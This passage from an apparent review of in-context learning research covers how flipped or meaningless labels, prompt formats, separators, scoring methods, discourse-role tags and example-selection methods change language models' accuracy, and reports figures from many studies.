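| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Meaningless | 50% | 90% |

Correct labels cannot separate the two cases. With flipped labels, a score of 50% is already a large movement away from the prior, although many papers treat it as the point where following the demonstrations begins. (Some papers count the flipped label as the right answer, which turns 10% into 90%.)

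A model that relied only on the demonstrations would lose 40 points with random labels and 80 with flipped ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found smaller losses in GPT-J but about the same ratio. With 40 demonstrations, averaged over 14 data sets, the model lost 15 points with random labels, 28 with flipped labels, and 12 when half the labels were correct and half were flipped.

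Kossen and colleagues also tested flipped and meaningless labels. Models learned ordinary labels fastest, the letters A and B more slowly, and flipped labels slowest. Whether A stood for positive or negative made no difference. The theory of competing explanations predicts this order, because the prior favours the ordinary labels, is neutral about the letters and disfavours the flipped labels.

The models learned to give flipped answers more often than chance, but they remained less confident in them than in ordinary answers, and the gap seemed to level off as the prompt filled with examples. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but then stopped making a difference. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot fully overcome what a model learned in training.

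Under the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to in-character answers, an apparent plateau may be slow progress against a strong prior. Demonstrations eventually overcome any prior, but each one adds less than the last. They also fitted the formula to flipped labels on financial news, with three possible answers. The model needed many more demonstrations to flip labels than to answer as a character, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on data not used in the fitting. When the prompt has a maximum length, it is hard to tell a true ceiling from very slow progress.

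### Model size and later training

At first, model size seemed to determine whether demonstrations could override the prior. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations of each class. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would have scored 9.7%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, fell to 31%. The smaller models' accuracy changed less and usually stayed at or above 50%.

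Replacing "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels, "foo" and "bar", also hurt small models much more than large ones. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing with 8 or 62 billion weights, but clearly better with 540 billion. Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges in large models.

Size alone can't explain this, though. The original GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, but its accuracy with flipped labels fell only to about the level of guessing, so Wei, Lu and colleagues grouped it with the small models. Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim that small models ignore flipped labels, because the small models they tested responded to them. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights got better at giving flipped answers as the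 number of demonstrations grew, on tasks that depend mainly on the text in the prompt. Still, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) supports the general trend. It repeated the flipped-label test with 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per data set, and again found that flipped labels changed larger models' answers more.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, also changes the balance between a model's prior and the examples. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned meaningless labels better than the original did, scoring 9.6% higher with eight billion weights. But it was worse at following flipped labels, and its accuracy didn't fall below guessing at any size, even when every label was flipped. Wei, Lu and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning helps a model learn from demonstrations but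 strengthens its prior even more.

A different kind of fine-tuning can partly reverse this. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM on prompts built from 22 data sets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, chosen from about 30,000. The model could then work out the task only from how the demonstrations paired inputs with labels. They tested the model on data sets and symbols not used in training.

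When the prompt gave instructions but used meaningless labels, symbol tuning raised the average accuracy of the model with 62 billion weights from 57.0% to 71.4%, and that of the smallest model, with eight billion weights, from 42.4% to 58.2%. But when the prompt had both instructions and ordinary labels, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6%, so that model may have lost some of its useful prior knowledge.

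The tuning data contained no flipped labels, yet after tuning the models gave flipped answers 26.5 to 34.0 percentage points more often, depending on their size. This returned them to about the level of the original PaLM or slightly above it. They followed the flipped labels much more often than chance on some data sets, but not significantly more often than chance on average. The weight a model gives to demonstrations is therefore partly a product of fine-tuning, and developers can change it without training on flipped labels.

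A model can also be fine-tuned directly on the unusual labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) found that models, mostly Google's Gemma-2, struggled severely with flipped labels when given only demonstrations and did much better when fine-tuned. The difference was similar on 23 hard reasoning tasks with correct answers. When the number of available examples rose from 30 to about 150, the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 27 billion weights rose from 62.6% to 72.6%, while its accuracy with demonstrations alone stayed at about 64%. But the prior still matters in fine-tuning. Kossen and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues (2021) in which replacing the ordinary labels also made fine-tuned models less accurate.

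### An override rate that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested whether newer small models can learn flipped labels, using eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The models did eight classification tasks, with up to eight demonstrations per prompt. The main result was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task, and Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels.

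The rate is the probability that a model's answer meets two conditions under flipped demonstrations:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

No answer can meet both conditions, because if the true label is "positive", the flipped label is "negative". A model would have an override rate of zero whether it followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly or ignored them. The result follows from the definition, so it gives no information about the models.

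On SST-2, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With the flipped demonstrations, its answers therefore agreed with the flipped labels 52.6% of the time, close to chance. These demonstrations cancelled the model's prior preference for the correct labels but did not make it follow the flipped ones reliably. An average near 50% could mean that the model was unsure about every review, or that it followed the flipped labels fully in some prompts and hardly at all in others.

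Other models in the study responded very differently to the same data:

| Model | Zero-shot | 8 correct | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 91.8% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
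| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

The base version of Llama, which has had no instruction tuning, agreed with the flipped labels 62.6% of the time. This contradicts the claim that models of this size cannot follow flipped labels. For most of these models, accuracy was still falling steeply between four and eight demonstrations, so we can't tell from a test that stops at eight where it would level off. Wei, Lu and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for tasks with two labels.

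The results for the two Llama models fit the earlier finding that instruction tuning strengthens the prior. With eight flipped demonstrations, the base model was less accurate than the instruction-tuned one on six of the eight tasks. Model size did not reliably predict resistance to flipped labels. On SST-2, the Gemma-3 model with four billion weights resisted them more than the versions with one billion and 12 billion.

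Krishna Kumar's prompts also told the models to classify each review by its sentiment. The examples with flipped labels therefore contradicted this instruction as well as the models' prior, and a model that kept giving accurate answers may have been following the instruction. Wei, Lu and colleagues used a template that marked only inputs and outputs, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

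Tasks with more than two labels show whether a model is following the wrong rule or is just confused. For news topics, Krishna Kumar shifted each of the four labels by one place so that, for example, every article about world affairs was labelled "sports". The instruction-tuned Llama gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%. More than a third of its answers were neither, so the wrong demonstrations mostly produced confusion. Halawi and colleagues got a different result with GPT-J and many more demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose to 40, the model chose the label indicated by the false ones about twice as often as at the start, so it was increasingly following the wrong rule.

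### Where false demonstrations take effect

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adjusts the internal state that the previous one produced. Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to investigate at which layer false demonstrations start to matter. It converts the internal state after a given layer directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. They applied it to 11 models, including three instruction-tuned ones.

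In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate whether the demonstrations had correct or flipped labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at nearly the same layer for every data set. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two data sets. In later layers, accuracy usually kept rising with correct labels, but it fell with flipped ones, so the model's intermediate predictions in that case were more accurate than its final answers.

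Halawi and colleagues tested this by switching off everything after layer 16 of GPT-J. Its average accuracy with flipped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect, but switching off the other components did little. GPT-NeoX's accuracy with flipped labels improved much less, from 45.2% to 46.1%.

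Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that copy as induction heads do, but match categories instead of repeated words. In one artificial task, the prompt labelled vegetables such as tomato and garlic as "sport". When the query was "beet", some heads attended to the labels of the earlier vegetables and raised the probability of "sport". They call these false induction heads.

Switching off the five strongest such heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap between correct and flipped demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 data sets. Switching off five random heads had little effect. The researchers had picked the five heads using only the artificial task, so the same heads apparently operate in quite different kinds of text.

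These findings are consistent with the model working out an answer from its prior, then partly overwriting it with labels copied from the prompt. A test with meaningless labels supports this. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with A and B, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy on film reviews, presumably because the model's prior did not link either letter to a sentiment. But the five heads account for less than half of the gap, and switching heads off can disturb a model in other ways, so copying may be only part of the reason false labels work.

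### Wrong reasoning and conflicting instructions

Many demonstrations contain a chain of reasoning as well as an answer. Min and colleagues cite Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), who found that wrong equations in worked maths problems did less harm than expected. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that faulty reasoning did much more harm when many demonstrations contained it. With 40 faulty demonstrations, accuracy halved on school maths problems and on questions about dates. It stayed fairly stable on a task about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, possibly because there are only two possible answers. With few demonstrations, the prior had limited the harm on all of these tasks.

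The same study found that a model with eight billion weights could follow flipped labels on tasks with a fixed set of answers if it reasoned step by step before answering. This also suggests that the limits found in small models depend on how researchers test them.

An example can also conflict with an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) redefined a word for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and then asked it to complete a sentence. For example, the prompt might redefine "letter" to mean "mouse" and then give the model "The cat chased the tiny gray" to complete. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

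Goworek and Dubossarsky then inserted one more sentence after the instruction. An ordinary sentence about a mouse, which did not comment on the instruction, made "mouse" the more likely completion again. A sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" belonged left the effect of the instruction almost unchanged. Without the instruction, the inserted sentences made little difference. We would expect this if the model is weighing explanations, because an ordinary use of "mouse" matters only when there is some doubt about what the word for a mouse is.

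The single sentence worked partly because it agreed with the model's prior. Examples that oppose both the prior and the instruction presumably need more repetition. Goworek and Dubossarsky describe related work by Camassa and Shiller (2026), in which models stopped following an instruction after repeated demonstrations contradicted it, and followed the demonstrated pattern instead.

Such results are hard to find for the strongest current models. The largest models in the flipped-label tests date from 2022 and 2023, and most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 used open models with at most 14 billion weights. The earlier trend suggests that today's models would follow flipped labels more readily, but they have also had much more training after the first stage, which can have the opposite effect. Camassa and Shiller found that standard capability tests did not predict well which models would abandon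 an instruction, so a model's general ability is probably not enough to predict whether it will follow flipped labels.

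## How much do format and wording matter?

Besides its label, a demonstration shows the model what inputs look like and what form an answer should take. The words around it can also indicate how to treat the input. Any of these cues can change the model's answers, even when every label is correct.

### Correct demonstrations that do harm

Qiu and colleagues tested this by rewriting demonstrations without making them wrong. In a sentiment task, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and changed the label from positive to negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations based on SST-2, and each demonstration repeated the instruction to do sentiment analysis. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the demonstrations with rewritten ones and averaged the results over 100 random runs. They left the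 test reviews unchanged. As a control, they replaced the reviews in the demonstrations with factual sentences such as "The sun rises in the east."

The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Zero-shot | None rewritten | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
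| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
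| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
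| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all the demonstrations rewritten, 12 of the 15 models scored lower than they did with no demonstrations, seven of them by more than five points and the other five by less than one. Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing. Larger models usually lost less, but Llama-2-70B lost far more than Llama-2-13B, and Qwen3.5-9B lost as much as the two-billion-parameter version.

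The irrelevant sentences did less harm than the rewritten reviews in every affected model except Llama-2-13B. They also did less harm than the random sentences in Min and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the repeated instruction made the task clear. So the rewritten reviews must have done something worse than make the task unclear.

### Inferring the kind of input

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model infers both the task and the kind of input to expect from the demonstrations. After seeing many reviews in which a phrase such as "I can't say" reverses a word of praise, the model may treat reversal as part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews.

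The evidence calculation from the film reviews shows how this could happen. Suppose labels either follow the meaning of the review or are the opposite of what its sentiment words suggest. The rewritten review of the wonderful film fits both explanations, so it doesn't favour either. An ordinary review fits only the first, and adds 2.94 to the log-odds in its favour. Rewriting therefore removes evidence that the model needs to distinguish the two explanations, and the damage should be greatest when the last ordinary demonstrations disappear. In all seven of the badly affected models, the largest drop came as the share of rewritten demonstrations rose from 75% to 100%.

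But at 75%, eight ordinary demonstrations remain, which should be plenty if the model follows Bayes' rule. Llama-2-7B still lost 20 points. It seems to use such evidence inefficiently, like the small transformers that Tong and colleagues trained on arithmetic.

The same account explains how a correct demonstration can have a negative leave-one-out utility. Let m be the share of the model's weight that falls on rewritten demonstrations, and w the weight on one of them. Deleting that one changes the share to

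(m − w) / (1 − w)

If all 32 demonstrations have equal weight and 16 are rewritten, deleting one rewritten demonstration lowers m from 50% to 48.4%. Between 25% and 75% rewritten, Llama-2-7B's error rose by about 0.36 points for each point of m, so the deletion should lower the error by about 0.6 points. The deleted demonstration's utility is therefore about −0.6 points. That is a loss of less than one review in the test set, which the zero-shot scores imply has 110 reviews.

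If this account is right, the rewritten demonstrations should help when the test reviews are rewritten in the same way. Qiu and colleagues ran that test too. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary demonstrations | Rewritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.8% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
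| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7% | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |

On rewritten reviews, 11 of the 15 models did better with rewritten demonstrations than with ordinary ones. This time the ordinary demonstrations often lowered accuracy, halving Llama-2-7B's. For most models, then, a demonstration's value depended on whether it resembled the test reviews.

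The two smallest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models contradict the account, because they got worse when the demonstrations matched the test. Guessing would score about 50%, so Qwen3.5-2B's 15.8% means it misread most of the reviews in a consistent way. It may have followed words such as "wonderful" and ignored the phrases that reversed them, which would also explain why it still scored 92.1% on ordinary reviews. Six models, including four of the five Llama models, also did worse with matching demonstrations than with none, which a mismatch between demonstrations and test reviews can't explain.

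The rewriting left the correct answers unchanged in the logic and mathematics experiments. For logic problems, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to up to eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises. On easy problems, no model lost more than one point. On hard ones, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its zero-shot score of 56.5%. Gemma-4-31B did slightly worse with ordinary demonstrations (85.9%) than with none (87.3%).

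For mathematics, they added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asked how many there were. They tested only the Llama-2 family. On complex problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the other two models did no worse. On simple problems, the smallest model lost nine points, the largest lost six, and the middle one gained slightly. These edits were designed to distract, so ordinary differences between a developer's demonstrations and users' questions probably do less harm.

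### Formats that mean the same

Even the layout of a demonstration can matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied capitalisation, separators and spacing but kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. Such a test might change "Review:" and "Label:" in the film prompt to "REVIEW:" and "LABEL:", and separate them with two vertical bars instead of a line break.

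"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, with up to 320 formats per task, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The effect persisted when the number of demonstrations increased from one to five, and also with larger models and instruction tuning.

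No format was best for every model. When either the 13-billion-weight or the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model led the other by at least two points, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. So a format that suits one model can make another look worse than it is.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between demonstrations. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects:

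| Model | Worst separator | Best separator | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 23.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 45.6 points |

A spread measures only the gap between the best and worst formats, so one bad format can make a fairly stable model look erratic. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The spread also depends on the test, and was under three points for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

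To find out why separators matter, Su and colleagues gave models a list of keys and values and asked for the value that matched one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Separating the entries with line breaks instead of spaces raised the model's attention score for the right key by 25%. A clear boundary may help the model separate one demonstration from the next. Naming the separator in the prompt raised the same model's average accuracy on common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8%, which is consistent with this explanation.

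### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A model can get a low score because the scoring program fails to recognise its correct answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) compared five ways of asking for an answer on seven sets of questions, without demonstrations. The average spread in scores was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. When the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, a standard data format, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with extra formatting marks. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies, so it gave the model an accuracy of 0.7%. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which may have cut off answers when the prompt asked for reasoning first.

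Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. One common scoring method takes the listed option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. With that method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was half a point. Human raters largely agreed with its judgments. Sclar and colleagues also scored models by ranking the options, so their spreads may overstate the differences people would notice.

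Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation, though. When people judged the replies in Hua and colleagues' study, the replies to all 12 wordings received the same verdict on only 73% of questions. As with single demonstrations, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found this pattern in four models. A single wording was rarely best or worst for every question, and the match between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions.

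Scoring can also make demonstrations look more useful than they are. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, examined the usual scoring of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but the scoring program took the last number in the reply as the answer. Without demonstrations, models often boxed the answer and then kept writing, so the program marked correct answers wrong. With demonstrations, they copied a layout the program could read. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the stronger models usually did at least as well without demonstrations as with them.

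They also replaced parts of the worked examples with "xxx". Under the uncorrected scoring, masking the questions lowered accuracy, and masking the reasoning as well lowered it further, but some of the benefit remained as long as the phrase "So the answer is" was still there. When they masked that phrase too, accuracy fell back to the uncorrected zero-shot level. Even with the corrected scoring, worked examples did improve the reasoning of older or very small models, including Llama-2-7B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

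More recent commercial models can also be sensitive to format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found that format mattered mainly when a model was close to the limit of how much text it could handle. It tested five models on individual facts about an invented world, given as plain text, prose, tables, or text with headings and bullet points. These were documents to search, not demonstrations. With up to 64,000 tokens of text, all five models recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% from plain text and 82 to 87% from the other formats. But at 512,000 tokens, plain text was the best format for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of that advantage came from refusals, since three quarters of its failures with headings and bullet points were replies that it had insufficient information.

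### The role given to a text

A single word can also tell a model what a piece of text is for. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave models 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Before each question, they inserted a false statement such as "The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option. The statement for each question stayed the same while the tag in front of it changed. They then counted how often the model chose the false answer:

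| Model | Correct with no statement | False answer, no tag | False answer, "Instruction:" | False answer, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 chose the false answer 80.2% of the time with the tag "Reference:". In another run on the same 500 questions, it chose the false answer 82.6% of the time with "Reference:" and 11.0% of the time with "Example:".

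This doesn't mean that demonstrations tagged "Example:" have little influence, because a demonstration answers a different question, whereas the false statement answered the very question the model had to solve. When that statement is tagged as a reference, it is presented as information about the right answer, but when it is tagged as an example, it can reasonably be read as showing what an answer looks like, so the model should still work out its own. The words are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the role the tag gives them.

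The "Example:" tag reduced the statement's influence without removing it. If GPT-5.5's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would choose the planted one only about 1.6% of the time.

Tests with one tag inside another showed that GPT-5.5 was not just reacting to a keyword. When Zhu and colleagues put the "Reference:" statement inside an "Example:", the model chose the false answer 28.2% of the time, much less than with "Reference:" alone. With the two tags swapped, it chose the false answer 26.2% of the time. Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, it assigned the false answer a much higher probability than the correct one with "Reference:", and a much lower probability with "Example:".

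The effect was weaker when the false answer was part of a short passage. GPT-5.5 then chose it 39.4% of the time with "Reference:" and 23.2% with "Example:". On maths problems from GSM8K, where the model had to calculate the answer, it never adopted a false answer presented as a previous solution.

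## Is it better to choose similar examples or varied ones?

Examples that resemble the query usually work best when the prompt holds only a few examples and similar questions have similar answers. Varied examples work better when an answer combines several parts, or when the pool to choose from contains many near-duplicates. The choice often matters less when the prompt holds hundreds of examples, but studies disagree about how much less.

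### Choosing by similarity

The simplest way to choose similar examples uses an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer encodes the query and every example in the pool, then adds the closest examples to the prompt. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 correctly answered 46 of 100 factual questions with the ten nearest examples and 31 with the ten farthest.

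They also tested GPT-3 on film reviews from IMDB, with three demonstrations per prompt. Accuracy averaged 88.0% with random demonstrations and reached 92.0% with the nearest ones. A majority vote among the nearest demonstrations' labels scored only 50.2%, so GPT-3 was not just repeating those labels. When an encoder fine-tuned on sentiment selected the demonstrations, however, the vote alone scored 92.5%, and GPT-3 scored 93.4%. The best encoder was therefore the one that measured similarity in sentiment, which determines the correct label in this task.

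A retriever can learn this kind of similarity from a language model. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, took each example in the pool and used word overlap to find 50 others with similar answers. They placed each of the 50 alone in a prompt and recorded the probability the model gave to the original example's right answer. They then trained a pair of encoders to place an input close to its five best candidates and far from its five worst. At test time, the retriever chooses examples using only the question.

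The tasks were to break complex questions into steps (BREAK) and to turn everyday commands into formal instructions (MTOP and SMCalFlow). The table shows the percentage of correct outputs from GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights:

| Demonstrations | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Most words in common with the query | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Trained retriever | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
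| Ranked using the right answer | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

Nobody could use the last method in practice, but it shows that the pool contained better demonstrations than the retriever found. Random demonstrations probably did so badly because the outputs used special notation, and a few random examples leave out most of the notation a given answer needs.

### Penalising near-duplicates

These methods score each example separately, so the highest-ranked examples may repeat one another. Suppose the query is again "The plot is thin, but I left smiling", and the pool contains these reviews:

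- A: "The story is weak, but I came out happy." (positive)
- B: "The story is slight, but I came out grinning." (positive)
- C: "The photography is lovely, but the script is dull." (negative)

If we ranked the reviews by similarity, we would choose A and B. Both fit the explanation that labels follow opinions, but they also fit the explanation that every review containing "but" is positive. Review C fits only the first explanation, so unlike B, it is evidence against the second.

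A determinantal point process is a formula that favours sets of dissimilar items. It gives each possible set S the probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

Here L is a table of the similarities between all the examples in the pool, L_S is the part of the table that concerns the set, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. For two examples with similarity s, the calculation is

```
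L_S = | 1  s |      det(L_S) = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²
      | s  1 |
```

If A and B have a similarity of 0.95, their determinant is 0.0975. If A and C have a similarity of 0.2, their determinant is 0.96, so the formula makes A and C almost ten times as probable a pair as A and B. Two identical examples have a determinant of zero. If each example is drawn as an arrow, the determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span, so it is close to zero when the arrows point in nearly the same direction.

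This version takes no account of the query. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, added it by multiplying each similarity by the relevance of both examples to the query. With relevance scores r₁ and r₂, the determinant for a pair becomes

r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose A and B are near-duplicates with a relevance of 0.9 each, and C has a relevance of 0.6. The pair A and B scores 0.064, and the pair A and C scores 0.28, so C replaces B even though C is less like the query. If C's relevance were only 0.2, the pair A and C would score 0.031, and A and B would be the better pair.

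A large pool contains too many possible sets to compare them all, so Ye and colleagues narrowed the pool to the nearest candidates and added examples one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the determinant most. They also trained their encoders on the scores of whole sets, using 50 random sets of 16 examples for each training input, whereas Rubin and colleagues' retriever had learned only from examples tested individually.

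Reducing repetition among the examples also helps more recent models, but only slightly. *KITE* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) adds examples one at a time, choosing each for how much information it adds about the query beyond what the chosen ones already provide, with a bonus for novelty. The paper tests four commercial models on seven classification data sets, with five demonstrations per prompt. Average accuracy was 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than with nearest neighbours. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 81.6% to 82.9%.

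With ten demonstrations instead of five, the gain grew from 1.0 to 1.9 points for GPT-4.1 and from 1.2 to 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. We would expect this if the gain comes from avoiding redundancy, since ten nearest neighbours are more likely to include near-duplicates than five. The comparison slightly favours KITE, because Singh and colleagues reported each method's best result across five similarity measures, and nearest neighbours performed about the same with all five.

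### Covering the parts of an answer

Variety matters more when no single example shows everything the model has to produce. For instance, to set up a meeting with David Lax's reports, the model has to look up who reports to him and create a calendar event. The examples most similar to the request might all be about creating events.

*Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) presents a method that tries to choose examples covering every part of the answer. A small fine-tuned model first drafts the formal instructions for the request, and a program splits the draft into overlapping parts of different sizes. Starting with the largest part, the program finds the examples that contain it and adds the one most similar to the request to the prompt. It then crosses off every part that this example covers and removes other examples with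 the same structure from the pool. It repeats these steps until the prompt has enough examples.

They also tried a simpler version that covers the words in the request and needs no draft. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs from OpenAI's Codex, with up to 24 demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary requests | Combined requests, 32 in the pool | Combined requests, none in the pool |
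|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Most similar | 81.7 | 50.3 | 17.0 |
| Determinantal point process | 79.3 | 59.7 | 34.7 |
| Covering the request's words | 83.3 | 69.7 | 35.3 |
| Covering the drafted answer's parts | 86.0 | 73.5 | 0.3 |

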